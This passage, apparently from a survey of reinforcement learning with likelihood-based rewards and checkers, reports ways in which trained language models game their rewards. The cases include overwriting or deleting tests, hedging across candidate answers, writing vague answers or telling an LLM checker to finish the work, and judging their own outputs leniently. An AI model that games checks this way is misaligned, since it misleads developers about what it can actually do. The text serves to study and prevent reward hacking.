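The policy does not see the reference answer while it reasons, so it cannot copy it, but it can hedge by naming several candidates. Suppose 6, 7 and 8 are equally likely to be right. Reasoning that lists all three can give the reference the same average probability as reasoning that commits to one, but the log reward favours the list because it heavily penalises giving the reference a low probability. The low sampled accuracy of models trained on log-probability is consistent with this hedging, although the policy could also hedge in the final answer alone.

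Showing the reference to the scoring model creates a more direct risk. Piao and Park add a second signal to the log-probability reward. It compares each reasoning token's probability when the prompt contains the answer with its probability under the starting model, which does not see the answer. If the answer is 42, the token "42" becomes far more probable once the prompt reveals it, so the signal can reward the policy for mentioning 42 before deriving it. Piao and Park acknowledge that their signal may respond to such cues, and they limit how much it can change an update and never let it reverse the update's direction. Without these limits, accuracy on the general benchmarks fell from 36.37% to 34.31%, but with them it rose to 37.04%.

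*NOVER* reports the clearest measured failures of reference likelihood. With only the ranking reward and a format check, some runs produced longer and longer reasoning that ended in garbled text. In others, the policy almost stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword, such as the name of the subject. The paper attributes this to a scoring model that no longer fitted the changing policy. NOVER therefore updates the scoring model every 100 steps, gives no reward to badly formatted outputs, and adds a reward for attempts that are both shorter and better than others. With all these changes, training remained stable for more than 200,000 steps.

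NOVER also tested the reward without reference stories. The policy wrote a story, and the reward depended on how probable a set of writing guidelines became as an assessment of the story. A policy could exploit this by putting the guidelines into the story. But people who compared 100 examples preferred these stories to the standard method's on all six criteria, so any such exploitation was probably minor.

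Small changes in the prompt's wording can also affect the reward. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three versions of the prompt. With one of them, VeriFree's average score dropped by 8.0 points at step 400, while RLPR's results stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues found that the exact place where the program inserts the reference also matters, because the last character of the tag before the answer can merge with neighbouring characters into a different token. The policy then receives a sequence it would not have written, and training becomes unstable. They avoided this by cutting the text one character earlier.

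Reference likelihood does avoid one failure of output likelihood. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment in which responses that passed a checker earned a bonus for being probable under the starting model. Their average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. They also grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became very repetitive. A policy cannot earn a reference-likelihood reward just by making its own output more probable, because the reward scores a fixed answer. Repetition in the reasoning raises the reward only if it makes that answer more likely.

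### Exploiting a checker

A checker that rejects right answers deprives the policy of some training signal, while one that accepts wrong answers can teach the policy to produce more of them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect of accepting wrong answers on tasks where a program could determine the true result exactly. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on weakened checkers while the exact checker scored every output. One overly lenient checker led to lower true reward than the exact checker in every repetition, and the difference was significant in most of them. Another lenient checker reduced true reward even more.

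Whether a checker repeats the same mistake across many problems may matter more than how many mistakes it makes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains that training on one problem also changes how the policy answers others. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts the answer "0" on 60 problems out of 100. Training makes "0" more likely on those problems, and this carries over to the other 40, where the checker rejects it and training makes it less likely. With 60 acceptances, the increases can outweigh the decreases, and the policy learns to write "0" everywhere. If the checker accepts "0" on only two problems, training on the other 98 suppresses it, so a rare mistake may do little harm.

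Checkers that are themselves language models give the policy something to persuade. The developers of NOVER trained policies on a collection of general questions using two such checkers. One was a model trained for the purpose, and the other was Gemini 2.0 Flash with a lenient or a strict prompt:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| Trained checker | 18.3% | 30.0% |
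| Gemini, lenient prompt | 21.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini, strict prompt | Training failed | 21.6% |
| NOVER | 28.1% | 36.6% |

With the lenient prompt, the policy learned to give vague answers that sounded acceptable, such as a rough idea instead of a precise result. With the trained checker, it sometimes wrote only the first steps and an instruction for the checker to finish the calculation. The checker then solved the problem itself and gave the policy credit. The strict prompt gave so few rewards that the smaller model could not learn.

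A stronger checker can prevent much of this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used language models to grade answers against lists of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose sharply while the scores from a panel of stronger models levelled off. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, HealthBench performance was still improving at the end of training.

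Even an accurate check can leave out part of what the developer wants. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes cases in which models trained on programming tasks passed tests by overwriting them, deleting parts of them or ending the program early. It also describes a subtler case, in which models on reasoning tasks give answers that the checker accepts but avoid the reasoning the task was meant to require. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training on final answers also encourages models to guess an answer and then test it instead of deriving it. If so, training on reference likelihood would do the same, because that likelihood is high after any reasoning that ends in the right answer.

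Using the policy as its own checker can fail completely. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model follow instructions and then judge whether it had met each requirement. Because both tasks used the same parameters, the model could increase its reward by judging more leniently. By step 400, its measured reward had risen, but its accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues needed labelled examples and an extra penalty to prevent this.

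VeriFree, RLPR and JEPO also use the policy to compute its own reward, but they make that reward harder to inflate. A model acting as a judge can mark every answer correct, whereas the probabilities of all possible answers to a question must add up to 1. The policy can raise the reference answer's probability only by making other answers less likely, which amounts to learning the right answer. However, the experiments with long answers showed that it can do this without any useful reasoning.
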